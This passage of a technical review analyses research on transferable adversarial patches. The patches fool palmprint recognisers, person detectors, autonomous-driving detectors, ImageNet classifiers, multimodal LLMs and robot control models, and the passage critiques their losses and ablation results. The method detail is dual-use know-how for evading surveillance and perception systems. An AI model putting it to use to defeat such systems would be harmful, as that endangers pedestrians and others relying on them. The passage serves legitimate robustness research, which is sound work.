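The first four are general-purpose networks, on which the square averages 92.5% and the cross 91.1%. The last three were designed for palmprints, and on these the square averages 47.1% and the cross 91.6%. The cross helps where the target depends on long, continuous lines. Like the face generator, it matches the attack to features that the relevant models share, rather than making the optimisation less prone to overfitting in general.

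It is also unclear how much of the gain is specific to transfer. When Liu and colleagues optimised the patches on CCNet itself, using the IITD palmprint collection, the square fooled CCNet on only 31.65% of images and the cross on 79.48%, so the cross was a stronger attack there even without transfer. On the Tongji collection, both shapes fooled CCNet more than 99% of the time, so a difference in transfer there would be better evidence of regularisation. Liu and colleagues do not say which collection they used for the test on unseen models.

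They did test the patches on different people and cameras. When patches optimised on Tongji were applied to IITD, the square fooled CCNet on 28.02% of images and the cross on 27.78%. The cross still did better on CompNet, CO3Net, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but its large advantage on CCNet had disappeared.

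## Person-detection patches trained with dropout-like methods

GenAP restricted face patches to the output of a generative model. *T-SEA* ("Transfer-based Self-Ensemble Attack"), by Huang, Chen and colleagues at Peking University (2022), instead regularised patches with techniques for training neural networks. Its goal is to hide people from several person detectors using only one of them as the substitute.

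A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a score for each class and an objectness score, which estimates the chance that the box contains any object. It discards boxes whose scores fall below a cut-off. The attacker places the same patch on every person in a photograph to try to push their boxes' scores below that cut-off.

### The older patch and its smoothness penalty

T-SEA builds on a patch by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, which later papers call AdvPatch. They trained it on YOLO v2, a fast convolutional detector, and printed it on a card about 40 centimetres wide. Their loss adds together the highest objectness score in the image, a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the patch's total variation:

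$$\mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{a,b}\Big[(p_{a+1,b}-p_{a,b})^2+(p_{a,b+1}-p_{a,b})^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

Here $p_{a,b}$ is the pixel in row $a$ and column $b$, and total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eleven pixels has a total variation of 1 if it changes from black (0) to white (1), whether in a single jump or gradually across the whole row. If the pixels alternate between black and white, the total variation is 10. The penalty therefore suppresses noise but allows sharp edges.

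Thys and colleagues used the smoothness penalty to get smooth colour transitions, not to improve transfer. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that smooth perturbations transfer better because they avoid overfitting to one model's fine-grained decision boundaries. T-SEA keeps the penalty, but its ablation does not test the attack without it.

The 2019 paper also describes an early case of overfitting. When Thys and colleagues minimised the product of the objectness and person scores, one patch came to look like a teddy bear, a class YOLO v2 recognises. They noted that such a patch would transfer less well to detectors trained without that class. Minimising objectness alone avoided this and hid more people, with 26.5% still detected compared with 39.3% when minimising the product. Even so, they wrote that their patches did not transfer well to very different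 architectures such as Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions before classifying them.

### A bound borrowed from model training

Huang and colleagues extend the analogy with training by treating the patch as the model and pairs of images and detectors as its training data. They start from a standard bound for a model $f$ chosen from a finite set of complexity $c$, using $N$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\sigma$,

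$$R_{\mathcal D}(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\log c+\log(1/\sigma)}{N}} ,$$

where $\hat R_S$ is the average loss on the training examples and $R_{\mathcal D}$ the expected loss on new ones. The gap shrinks with more examples or a simpler model. For a patch, $N$ becomes the number of image-detector pairs and $c$ the complexity of the patch. Random changes to the images and the detector are meant to increase $N$, and masking part of the patch is meant to reduce $c$.

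The bound motivates the three regularisers, but taken literally it is far too loose to guarantee that they work. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values with 256 levels each, so $\log c$ is about 1.5 million if $c$ counts the possible patches. With 614 training images and one detector, the square root comes to about 49, while the loss ranges only from 0 to 1. Altered copies of the same images and detector do not add independent examples. Masking does not shrink the set of possible patches, because the final attack uses the whole patch.

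### Three sources of randomness

The first regulariser is mild image augmentation. The attacker flips, crops and slightly rotates the training photographs and slightly alters their colours. Huang and colleagues keep these changes small so that the images still look like natural photographs.

ShakeDrop alters the detector. Many networks contain residual blocks, which add the output $F(z)$ of a few layers to the block's input $z$. ShakeDrop multiplies that output by a random factor:

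$$z_{\text{out}}=z+(\beta+\alpha-\beta\alpha)\,F(z).$$

Here $\beta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. If $\beta=1$, the factor is 1 and the block works normally. If $\beta=0$, the factor is $\alpha$, so the layers' contribution ranges from zero to twice its usual size. The attacker thus trains the patch against many variants of one detector. When computing gradients, the attacker replaces $\beta$ with a fresh draw. Half the time the two draws differ, and the gradient is then computed for a slightly different network from the one that produced the output.

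The third regulariser, patch cutout, covers a random square of the patch with mid-grey in 90% of training steps. The square is 40% as wide as the patch, so it hides up to 16% of the area. The rest of the patch has to work without the hidden part, which discourages reliance on any one region. The 2020 interaction penalty was designed with a similar aim.

### How much the regularisers added

Huang and colleagues trained each patch on 614 photographs from the INRIA pedestrian collection and tested it on another 288. Their eight detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and six versions of YOLO. In each experiment, one was the substitute and the other seven were held out.

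The measure is mean average precision (mAP), and a lower score means a stronger attack. Each detector's own output on the clean photographs counts as correct, so mAP without a patch is 100. A plain grey patch lowers the average mAP on the held-out detectors to 75.0 by covering part of each person. The table gives results with YOLO v2 as the substitute model.

| Patch | YOLO v2 (substitute) | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Seven held-out detectors |
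|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 67.75 | 61.75 | 72.05 | 74.95 |
| Older patch | 5.66 | 39.27 | 41.28 | 36.46 |
| Older patch with new training settings | 3.61 | 29.73 | 23.82 | 16.59 |
| Full T-SEA | 1.73 | 16.38 | 20.55 | 9.16 |

The new training settings change the learning-rate schedule and the patch size. The old schedule could cut the learning rate sharply when progress paused, which left the patch poorly optimised. The new one lowers it more steadily. Huang and colleagues also reduced the patch's length during training from 20% to 15% of the person's box. They argue that this produces broad patterns that survive shrinking, although the effect is attributed to a larger scale in the caption of the plot they cite.

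These two changes account for 19.9 of the 27.3 points gained, or 73%. The three regularisers contributed less, but still removed 45% of the mAP that remained. Transfer improved greatly when the patch was optimised more thoroughly on YOLO v2, although the change in patch size may explain some of that. If overfitting to YOLO v2 had been the older patch's main problem, the extra optimisation should have made transfer worse.

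ShakeDrop's part in this result is uncertain because the paper defines the method only for residual blocks, and the standard version of YOLO v2 has none. Augmentation and cutout may have produced most of the improvement from 16.59 to 9.16.

T-SEA beat the older patch with all eight substitutes, lowering the mean held-out mAP from 46.8 to 25.5. The choice of substitute still mattered a great deal. Patches trained on YOLO v3-tiny reduced that detector's mAP to 0.5, but the other detectors averaged 47.9.

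### The YOLO v5 ablation

To test the regularisers separately, Huang and colleagues used YOLO v5 as the substitute.

| Training method | YOLO v5 (substitute) | Seven held-out detectors |
|---|---|---|
| "E-baseline" | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| With image augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| With patch cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

The first row of the ablation is labelled "E-baseline", the paper's name for the older patch with the new training settings, but both figures in that row are identical to those for the older patch elsewhere in the paper, so one of the labels must be wrong. If the row shows the older patch, the improvement from 48.25 to 19.59 includes the effect of the new settings, and the ablation overstates the regularisers' combined effect. It is also unclear whether the three rows with a single regulariser use the new settings.

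Only image augmentation shows the trade-off expected of a regulariser. Cutout improved transfer but also strengthened the attack on the substitute, roughly halving its mAP from 13.39 to 6.80. This suggests that the original patch was poorly optimised and not just overfitted to YOLO v5. The substitute was scored on new photographs, so Cutout may also have reduced overfitting to the training photographs. The loss on the training photographs would help to distinguish these explanations.

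A comparison of optimisers supports the first one. Huang and colleagues originally trained the older patch with Adam. Switching to I-FGSM's signed steps lowered mAP from 13.39 to 8.47 on YOLO v5 and from 48.25 to 32.93 on the held-out detectors. This gain in transfer was almost as large as cutout's, without any added regulariser. Adding momentum made little further difference, with held-out mAP at 33.51. With full T-SEA, the choice among five optimisers mattered much less, and held-out mAP ranged from 15.4 to 19.6.

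### A natural-looking patch that transferred poorly

T-SEA's comparison also includes a natural-looking patch drawn from a generative model. With YOLO v2 as the substitute, this patch left the held-out detectors with an average mAP of 61.45, a much weaker attack than the older patch, which left them with 36.46. It was also weaker on YOLO v2 itself, where mAP was 38.03 compared with 5.66 for the older patch. Measured against a plain grey patch, the older patch kept 62% of its effect when transferred to the held-out detectors, while the natural-looking patch kept only 45%. A manifold constraint can therefore weaken an attack without making its remaining effect more transferable.

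The patch comes from *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* by Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), who wanted patches that people would not find suspicious. They searched the latent codes of BigGAN, usually with its class set to "dog", and limited the size of each number in the code to keep the picture realistic. Loosening the limit made the attack stronger but the picture less natural. They considered this trade-off inevitable because detectors learn to ignore most natural variation.

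GenAP used its generator for almost the opposite purpose, to draw facial features that recognition models would respond to. A picture of a dog doesn't help hide a person in the same way. The poor result is therefore evidence against the idea that any natural-looking patch will transfer well, but not against using a generator suited to the attack.

Limited capacity probably contributed too, since the BigGAN code has 120 numbers, compared with 270,000 colour values in a T-SEA patch. When Hu and colleagues trained one patch on YOLO v2, YOLO v3 and YOLO v4-tiny together, YOLO v2 still had an mAP of 49.4, although training on YOLO v2 alone had lowered it to 12.1. Training with every random transformation at once also failed, and Hu and colleagues suggested that the latent space might be too limited to contain a patch robust to all of them.

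The natural-looking patch is weaker in T-SEA's comparison than in the original paper, with an average mAP of 61.3 compared with 40.7 on the five held-out detectors they share. The older patch was also weaker in T-SEA's tests, at 34.1 compared with 17.4 in the original paper, but it clearly beat the natural-looking patch in both papers. A difference in patch size could explain why both patches did worse in T-SEA's tests. Hu and colleagues found that shrinking their patch from a scale of 0.25 to 0.15 raised YOLO v4-tiny's mAP from 5.9 to 36.8.

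### Other photographs and a stricter measure

That order changed on other photographs. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested patches for YOLO v2 on eight other datasets, seven of them made up of high-resolution street scenes from vehicle cameras. The table shows their results averaged over the seven held-out detectors.

| Patch | mAP | Images with a fully hidden person |
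|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 83.7 | 20.4% |
| Older patch | 78.5 | 26.1% |
| Natural-looking patch | 69.5 | 36.1% |
| T-SEA | 50.1 | 35.3% |
| P³A | 35.3 | 45.7% |

T-SEA still has a much lower mAP than either earlier patch, but its average is 50.1 here, compared with 9.2 on INRIA. The older of those two patches does little better than random noise. People appear smaller in street scenes, so a patch that relies on fine detail may lose that detail.

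The last column uses a stricter measure introduced by Cao and colleagues. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them, and an attack on an image succeeds if at least one person is hidden. Cao and colleagues argue that mAP overstates the danger, because it also falls when a detector splits a pedestrian into several small boxes, and a car would still stop for those. By the stricter measure, T-SEA has no advantage over the natural-looking patch. A weakness of this measure is that an attack on a crowded scene succeeds even if the detector misses only one person. That may be why even random noise succeeds on a fifth of the images.

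P³A keeps T-SEA's regularisers but changes the loss to account for how well a bounding box covers the person, and pads some training photographs so that people take up less of the image. Its improvement over T-SEA suggests that some of T-SEA's failures came from an unsuitable loss and a mismatch in image scale rather than from overfitting to the substitute. In the P³A paper's small road test with printed patches, the longest time a detector lost the pedestrian was 0.40 seconds with the older patch, 0.30 seconds with T-SEA and 2.30 seconds with P³A.

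### Weighting two substitutes

T-SEA imitates a collection of detectors by altering one. AdvAD, from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, uses two real ones, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and keeps cutout and total variation. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the detectors' losses, $\sum_m\alpha_mL_m$, and adjusts the weights during training:

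$$\alpha_m\leftarrow\alpha_m-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial\alpha_m}=\alpha_m-\eta L_m .$$

The attacker then rescales the weights. Zhu and colleagues want to stop detectors with large losses from dominating, but a large loss here means that the patch is not yet fooling that detector. If two equally weighted detectors have losses of 0.6 and 0.2 and $\eta=0.1$, the weights become 0.48 and 0.52. The rule gives less weight to the detector that is harder to fool, which seems a poor way to find a weakness that both detectors share.

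The weighting has little effect in the MS-COCO ablation. All figures are mAP, and SSD is the only held-out detector.

| Version of AdvAD | YOLOv5 (substitute) | Faster R-CNN (substitute) | SSD (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| Without dynamic weighting | 23.90 | 29.66 | 32.18 |
| Without patch cutout | 23.84 | 29.90 | 33.10 |
| Without classification loss | 23.32 | 34.23 | 30.29 |
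| Without total variation | 25.04 | 37.81 | 31.87 |

Dynamic weighting improved the attack on SSD by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Cutout improved it most, but by only one point, far less than in T-SEA's ablation. Total variation made a large difference on Faster R-CNN, one of the substitutes, and almost none on SSD. The classification loss strengthened the attack on Faster R-CNN but weakened it on SSD, so it may have increased overfitting.

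Choosing different substitutes had larger effects, but adding a second substitute doesn't guarantee better transfer. A patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered SSD's mAP to 21.00 but left the held-out Faster R-CNN at 33.87, about the same as the 33.57 from the older patch trained on YOLOv5 alone.

In the same study, T-SEA did slightly worse than the older patch, with an average mAP over the three detectors of 34.2, compared with 32.1 for the older patch. Zhu and colleagues averaged mAP over all object classes, whereas T-SEA's developers trained and tested it on people. That may explain some of the reversal, but T-SEA's advantage clearly depends on the test. AdvAD's average of 28.3 comes mostly from detectors used to train the patch, and the study includes no transformer detector.

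### Feature losses and transformer detectors

T-SEA leaves transformer detectors to future work and states that ShakeDrop cannot be applied to them directly. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests transformers, but with camouflage that covers a whole car, which gives the attacker far more surface than a patch on a person. Its method, JMOF, optimises the car's texture in a simulator using two convolutional substitutes (YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt) and two transformer substitutes (Swin-T and ViTDet).

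One part of the loss lowers the detectors' confidence in any box that overlaps the car. Another acts on intermediate features, as TAP did for whole images. For each of $L$ layers, Liu and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the features inside the car's outline and minimise

$$\mathcal L_{fea}=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\left(1+\mu_l^2+\sqrt{\sigma_l^2+\varepsilon}\right),$$

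where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Whereas TAP rewards any large change in the features, this loss makes them weak and uniform, so that nothing inside the outline stands out. The reasoning is that different detectors compute similar intermediate features even when their final layers differ.

The method also includes total variation, a smoothness penalty, and a form of cutout that hides random blocks of the texture before the simulator wraps it around the car. The attack loss affects only the visible side of the car, but the smoothness penalty acts on the whole texture, so it could erase useful patterns on the far side. Liu and colleagues prevent this by leaving hidden areas unchanged at each step.

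They choose substitutes with dissimilar gradients, then combine those gradients separately in each 16-by-16 block of the texture. Within a block, they make the gradients perpendicular and equally long before adding them, and they give more weight to detectors that are harder to fool, which is the reverse of AdvAD's weighting. For two gradients of equal length and weight, the sum points the same way as a plain average but does not shrink when the two conflict. Blocks on which the detectors disagree therefore have more influence than under plain averaging.

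The table gives attack success rates, meaning the share of images in which the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%.

| Version of JMOF | Four substitutes | Held-out convolutional detectors | Held-out transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without detection loss | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Without feature loss | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without total variation | 63.7% | 67.9% | 66.5% |
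| Without protection of hidden areas | 66.6% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
| Without texture dropout | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Gradients combined over the whole texture | 62.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% |

Liu and colleagues take the drop in success without the feature loss as support for their view that attacks on final outputs overfit, but success fell more on the substitutes (18.9 points) than on the held-out groups (13.3 and 15.1 points). Texture dropout improved success on all three groups by between 6 and 7 points. Both components strengthened the attack in general, as cutout did in T-SEA, and neither produced the trade-off expected of a regulariser. The tests used simulated locations outside the training set, so some of the gain may come from less overfitting to particular scenes.

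Total variation helped all three groups by 13 to 14 points here, whereas in AdvAD it made almost no difference to the held-out detector. A camera sees a car's texture from many angles and at distances of up to 40 metres, so fine noise would be lost. The benefit may therefore come more from handling changes in view than from handling changes in detector.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of substitutes from two to five. Pairing Faster R-CNN with Cascade R-CNN, which has a similar design, worked much less well than combinations that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Transfer improved as the number rose to four, but adding a fifth detector, RTMDet, improved it only slightly further. They say this is because the other four already largely covered RTMDet's gradients.

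The 80.0% success rate on held-out transformers is the best evidence in these studies that such methods work beyond convolutional detectors. Two of the four substitutes were themselves transformers, so the result does not show that an attack can transfer from one family to the other. Versions with a single substitute give better evidence on this. The camouflage built on Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than the one built on YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were also more similar to those of the convolutional targets, so gradient similarity predicted transfer better than architecture type did.

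## Patches that match a distribution of features

JMOF's feature loss weakens whatever features the attacked car produces. *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a patch that moves the features of many attacked images towards those of real images from a class the attacker chooses, such as "bird house". This one patch, placed beside the main object in any photograph, is meant to make image classifiers report that class.

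### Boundaries, points and distributions

An image classifier's encoder turns the image into a feature vector, and usually a final linear layer divides the space of feature vectors into classes. Most earlier patches maximise the substitute's probability for the chosen class, which pushes feature vectors across the nearest boundary. Labarbarie and colleagues object that this boundary depends on one model's weights, and another model's boundary may lie elsewhere. They add that the feature vectors may end up far from those of any real image, where there is little reason to expect different models to agree.

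In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) perturbed a whole image until its features at one layer resembled those of a single image from the chosen class, rather than a distribution of features. The attack should transfer if different models learn similar deep features and arrange the classes similarly. It raised targeted success by 32.6 points over a momentum attack on the output when transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

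A patch has to work on many photographs, and Labarbarie and colleagues argue that pushing the feature vectors of all those photographs onto one point is likely to fail. The result also depends on which image supplies the point. If a target model misclassifies that image, even a perfect match may not transfer. The features of a whole class depend less on any one image, so the researchers expected the distribution of those features to be a more stable target across models.

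### Optimal transport

Optimal transport studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. Suppose that one feature has the values 1, 2 and 6 on three attacked images and 3, 4 and 8 on three real pictures of bird houses. Pairing the values in order moves each by 2. Pairing 1 with 8, 2 with 3 and 6 with 4 moves them by 3.33 on average. The distance between the two sets is the smallest average movement over all pairings, which here is 2.

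Feature vectors have hundreds of components, so the patch objective uses squared Euclidean distance as the cost. For $n$ attacked images with vectors $x_i$ and $m$ target images with vectors $y_j$, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2^2=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\pi_{ij}\ge0$ is the share of weight that goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$. Each attacked image sends out a total of $1/n$ and each target image receives $1/m$. In the example, this squared distance is 4.

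A sliced version avoids searching for the best pairing in many dimensions. The attacker projects all the vectors onto a random direction, reducing each to a single number, then sorts both sets and pairs them in order. Labarbarie and colleagues average the result over 500 directions. Sliced transport scales better in theory, but with the small batches used here, the two versions took similar times, 19 and 20 minutes per patch.

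They prefer transport to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions. That divergence is infinite when two distributions do not overlap, however far apart they are, so it gives the attacker no gradient to follow.

The full objective for a patch $\delta$ and chosen class $y$ is

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{X,t,e}\Big[\sum_{l\in L}W_2^2\big(\mu^{(l)}_{A(\delta,X,e,t)},\,\nu^{(l)}_y\big)+\mathrm{TV}(\delta)\Big].$$

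Here $A$ applies a random transformation $t$ to the patch and pastes it into the images $X$ at position $e$. $\mu^{(l)}$ is the distribution of the attacked images' features at layer $l$, and $\nu_y^{(l)}$ is that of the chosen class. In most experiments $L$ contains only the encoder's last layer. The last term is total variation, the smoothness penalty from the 2019 person-detection patch. The attacker normalises the two gradients and gives the smoothness gradient a tenth of the weight. The patches used for comparison had the same training recipe, so neither smoothness nor random transformations should explain the differences in transfer.

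### Results on ImageNet classifiers

Labarbarie and colleagues used ten substitute models, one at a time, and nine chosen classes. They optimised each patch on 40,000 ImageNet validation images and tested it on the other 10,000. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide and covered about 10% to 16% of the image. The researchers kept them away from the centre to avoid hiding the main object. An attack counted as successful only if the target model gave the chosen label.

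The target models fall into six families: convolutional networks trained with older methods, such as the original ResNets and DenseNets; ResNet-50s trained with newer methods; EfficientNet; ConvNeXt; DeiT; and Swin. DeiT and Swin are transformers, and the rest are convolutional. The table gives each method's results with the family of substitutes that produced its highest average.

| Method | What the attacker optimises | Lowest family | Average | Highest family |
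|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (2017) | Probability of the chosen class | 2.2% | 15.5% | 37.3% |
| LaVAN | The same, while lowering the true class | 2.3% | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Logit | Raw score of the chosen class | 2.2% | 7.6% | 26.6% |
| TnT | Class probability, through a flower generator | 0.7% | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Casper and colleagues' patch | Class probability, through a generator's inner layers | 0.3% | 3.8% | 14.9% |
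| TTP | Match to the class's output probabilities | 2.3% | 13.8% | 31.9% |
| M3D | Success despite disagreement between two models | 0.8% | 5.2% | 17.1% |
| Point matching | Distance to one image's features | 4.4% | 13.6% | 32.8% |
| Exact transport | Distance to the class's features | 8.1% | 21.1% | 49.1% |
| Sliced transport | The same, along random directions | 8.9% | 22.6% | 45.3% |

TTP and M3D came from work on norm-bounded perturbations, and neither beat GAP, the oldest patch in the comparison. This fits the 2021 argument that whole-image methods do not simply carry over to patches. But both originally trained a generator to perturb each image separately, and converting them to produce one patch for all images may have weakened them.

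### Which architectures transfer poorly

The next table breaks down the exact version's success by family. The last row is a control that replaces the patch with a picture of a real object from the chosen class.

| Substitute | Older CNNs | Newer ResNet-50s | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older CNNs | 39.7% | 13.0% | 8.3% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Newer ResNet-50s | 19.0% | 11.4% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
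| EfficientNet | 35.1% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 3.5% | 12.2% | 0.9% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| DeiT | 22.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 9.3% |
| Swin | 20.6% | 17.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 13.6% | 49.1% |
| Picture of the object | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Patches made with ConvNeXt barely outperform the picture against older CNNs, EfficientNet and DeiT. Patches made with any of those three families also do poorly against ConvNeXt and Swin, and using an ensemble of up to four older CNNs did not significantly help.

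Patches transfer fairly well between ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, so transfer doesn't depend only on which of these two types a model belongs to. ConvNeXt and Swin probably respond to similar features, because ConvNeXt's designers borrowed heavily from Swin. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. DeiT patches fool older CNNs on 22.3% of images, but patches from older CNNs fool DeiT on only 4.9%.

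Adversarially trained targets resisted almost completely. Swin patches lowered their accuracy from 65.4% to 57.7%, but only 0.7% of images received the chosen label.

### Defences, printed patches and video

The remaining tests used patches from Swin. Against a defence that smooths image regions with strong local gradients, exact transport still averaged 16.4%, compared with 6.6% for point matching and 1.0% for GAP. Printing and scanning the "bird house" patches reduced exact transport from 20.0% to 12.6% and point matching from 8.7% to 4.5%.

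In a physical test, Labarbarie and colleagues filmed a banana, a cup and a keyboard while moving a printed patch around each object. Exact transport succeeded in 29.3% of attempts, sliced transport in 23.4% and point matching in 9.3%. Every other method stayed below 2%. In a separate test beside the cup, rotating the exact-transport patch by 45 degrees reduced its success rate from 14.8% to 7.1%.

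Using Swin as the substitute model put GAP at a disadvantage. In the digital tests, GAP's average success rate was 15.5% with EfficientNet as the substitute but 2.1% with Swin, so it was already low before anyone added a defence or printed the patch. A physical comparison using each method's best substitute would probably show a smaller difference.

### Features or distributions?

Point matching attacks features without using a distribution, so comparing it with GAP and transport can separate the effect of attacking features from the effect of matching a distribution. The averages below cover the five model families other than the substitute's own.

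| Substitute | GAP | Point matching | Exact transport | Sliced transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older CNNs | 4.9% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Newer ResNet-50s | 5.6% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| EfficientNet | 12.6% | 4.8% | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.5% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| DeiT | 1.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Swin | 1.3% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 18.0% |

With ConvNeXt and DeiT as substitutes, point matching provides about three-quarters or more of exact transport's gain over GAP, so attacking features seems to matter more there than using a distribution. With Swin, most of the gain comes from replacing the point with a distribution. With the first three families, point matching does worse than GAP, and exact transport roughly matches GAP or improves on it slightly. So attacking features is not enough by itself, and the benefit of using a distribution depends heavily on the substitute.

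Much of that benefit may come from avoiding a poor choice of target point. Labarbarie and colleagues tried three random target points for the class "Australian terrier". With ResNet-50, the resulting patches averaged 0.1%, 8.1% and 9.9% across the target families, so the best point matched the 9.9% from transport. With Swin-T, the points gave 1.7%, 8.3% and 0.1%, all below the 16.1% from transport.

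The cleanest test varied the number of target images from 1 to 900 with Swin-T as the substitute. With a single target image, the exact transport distance reduces to the average squared distance to one point, so the two objectives coincide. Average success rose as the number of images grew. This supports using many target images, but the attacker may not need to match the shape of their distribution. The squared distance splits into two parts,

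$$W_2^2(\mu,\nu)=\|\bar\mu-\bar\nu\|_2^2+W_2^2(\mu_0,\nu_0),$$

where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$ are the means and $\mu_0$ and $\nu_0$ are the distributions after subtracting them. In the example, the means are 3 and 5, and their squared difference of 4 accounts for the whole distance. Aiming at the class's average feature vector would also use every target image and might be just as stable. The paper does not include this control.

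The comparison also leaves out the closest rival, which Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues introduced in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020). They trained small classifiers to estimate how likely a layer's features are to come from a given class, then perturbed whole images to raise that probability. Their method had a targeted success rate of 18.1% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 2.2% for a momentum attack on the output. It also beat point matching. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) extended the method to several layers. Labarbarie and colleagues excluded the extended version because of the extra training and did not test the single-layer one, so their results do not show whether transport is better than other ways of describing a class's features.

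The most direct evidence of overfitting comes from a test that kept Swin-T's encoder and trained a new final layer with similar accuracy. GAP's success fell by 61.4%, while exact transport's fell by 5.6% and sliced transport's by 0.3%. GAP had clearly overfitted to the old final layer. But neither the transport attacks nor point matching use that layer, and point matching was not tested. The result therefore favours attacking features but gives little evidence on whether matching a distribution helps. It also does not show whether transport patches overfit to the encoder.

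Adding an earlier layer to the objective gave some evidence that they do. With Swin substitutes, it raised exact transport's average success rate on the other five families from 15.6% to 18.5%, while success within the Swin family fell from 49.1% to 48.4%. Adding a third, still earlier layer weakened the attack everywhere, and with sliced transport, adding even the second layer lowered the average.

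Changing the substitute can also make it unnecessary to match a distribution. GAP patches from adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S averaged 19.0% success over the five ordinary families other than Swin, and exact transport from the same substitutes averaged 18.2%. Both are slightly higher than the 18.0% that sliced transport achieved on those families with Swin as the substitute. However, GAP's success varied much more between families, with 43.1% on older CNNs and 3.4% on ConvNeXt.

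### Later work

The only published attempt to repeat the experiments appears to be a student blog, Jawhar and Rahmoune's *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch Attacks*. They found that the released code was poorly documented and lacked a function for extracting features, and they did not have enough computing power for ImageNet. They wrote their own function but produced no attack results, so they neither confirmed nor contradicted the original findings.

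*Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also uses optimal transport, but to match one image to another. It perturbs a whole image within a pixel limit to make commercial models describe it as a different picture. It groups the local features of each picture into three or five clusters and uses transport to pair the clusters. This distribution describes the parts of one image, whereas the patch objective's distribution describes many images of a class.

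The 2026 extension of that work, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, identifies a way transport itself could cause overfitting. Ordinary transport must match every cluster, even those with no good counterpart, and these forced matches may reflect accidental similarities in the substitute model. The extension relaxes this requirement for weak matches. The patch objective has the same requirement, so some attacked images are still pulled towards an unusual picture of a bird house. Nobody seems to have tested the relaxed version on patches.

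Evidence on transfer between convolutional networks and transformers is mixed. In street-scene segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a patch was practically useful only against the model used to train it. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches for convolutional detectors transferred to transformer classifiers, but it leaves comparisons with random noise and harmless patches to future work, so some of the effect could come from covering part of the image.

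## Patches against robot control models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In OpenVLA, a widely used open model, a vision encoder computes features from the image, and a projector converts them into inputs for a language model. The language model combines these inputs with the instruction, and an action head converts the result into a command of seven numbers that move, rotate, and open or close the gripper. The model then repeats this with a new image.

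Researchers test most attacks on these models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. They report task success, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

### Patches fitted to one robot model

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) introduced several patches that target the model's output. One, UADA, maximises the squared difference between the correct command and the predicted one. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that such patches adapt to a single model and are less effective on others. In their tests, a UADA patch reduced OpenVLA's task success to 0% but left a related fine-tuned model at 41.25%.

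In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop in transfer to less related models. They built patches on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Spatial suite. The table gives average task success for models they had not used to build the patches.

| Patch | Three other OpenVLA models | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
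| Picture of a robot arm | 55.3% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
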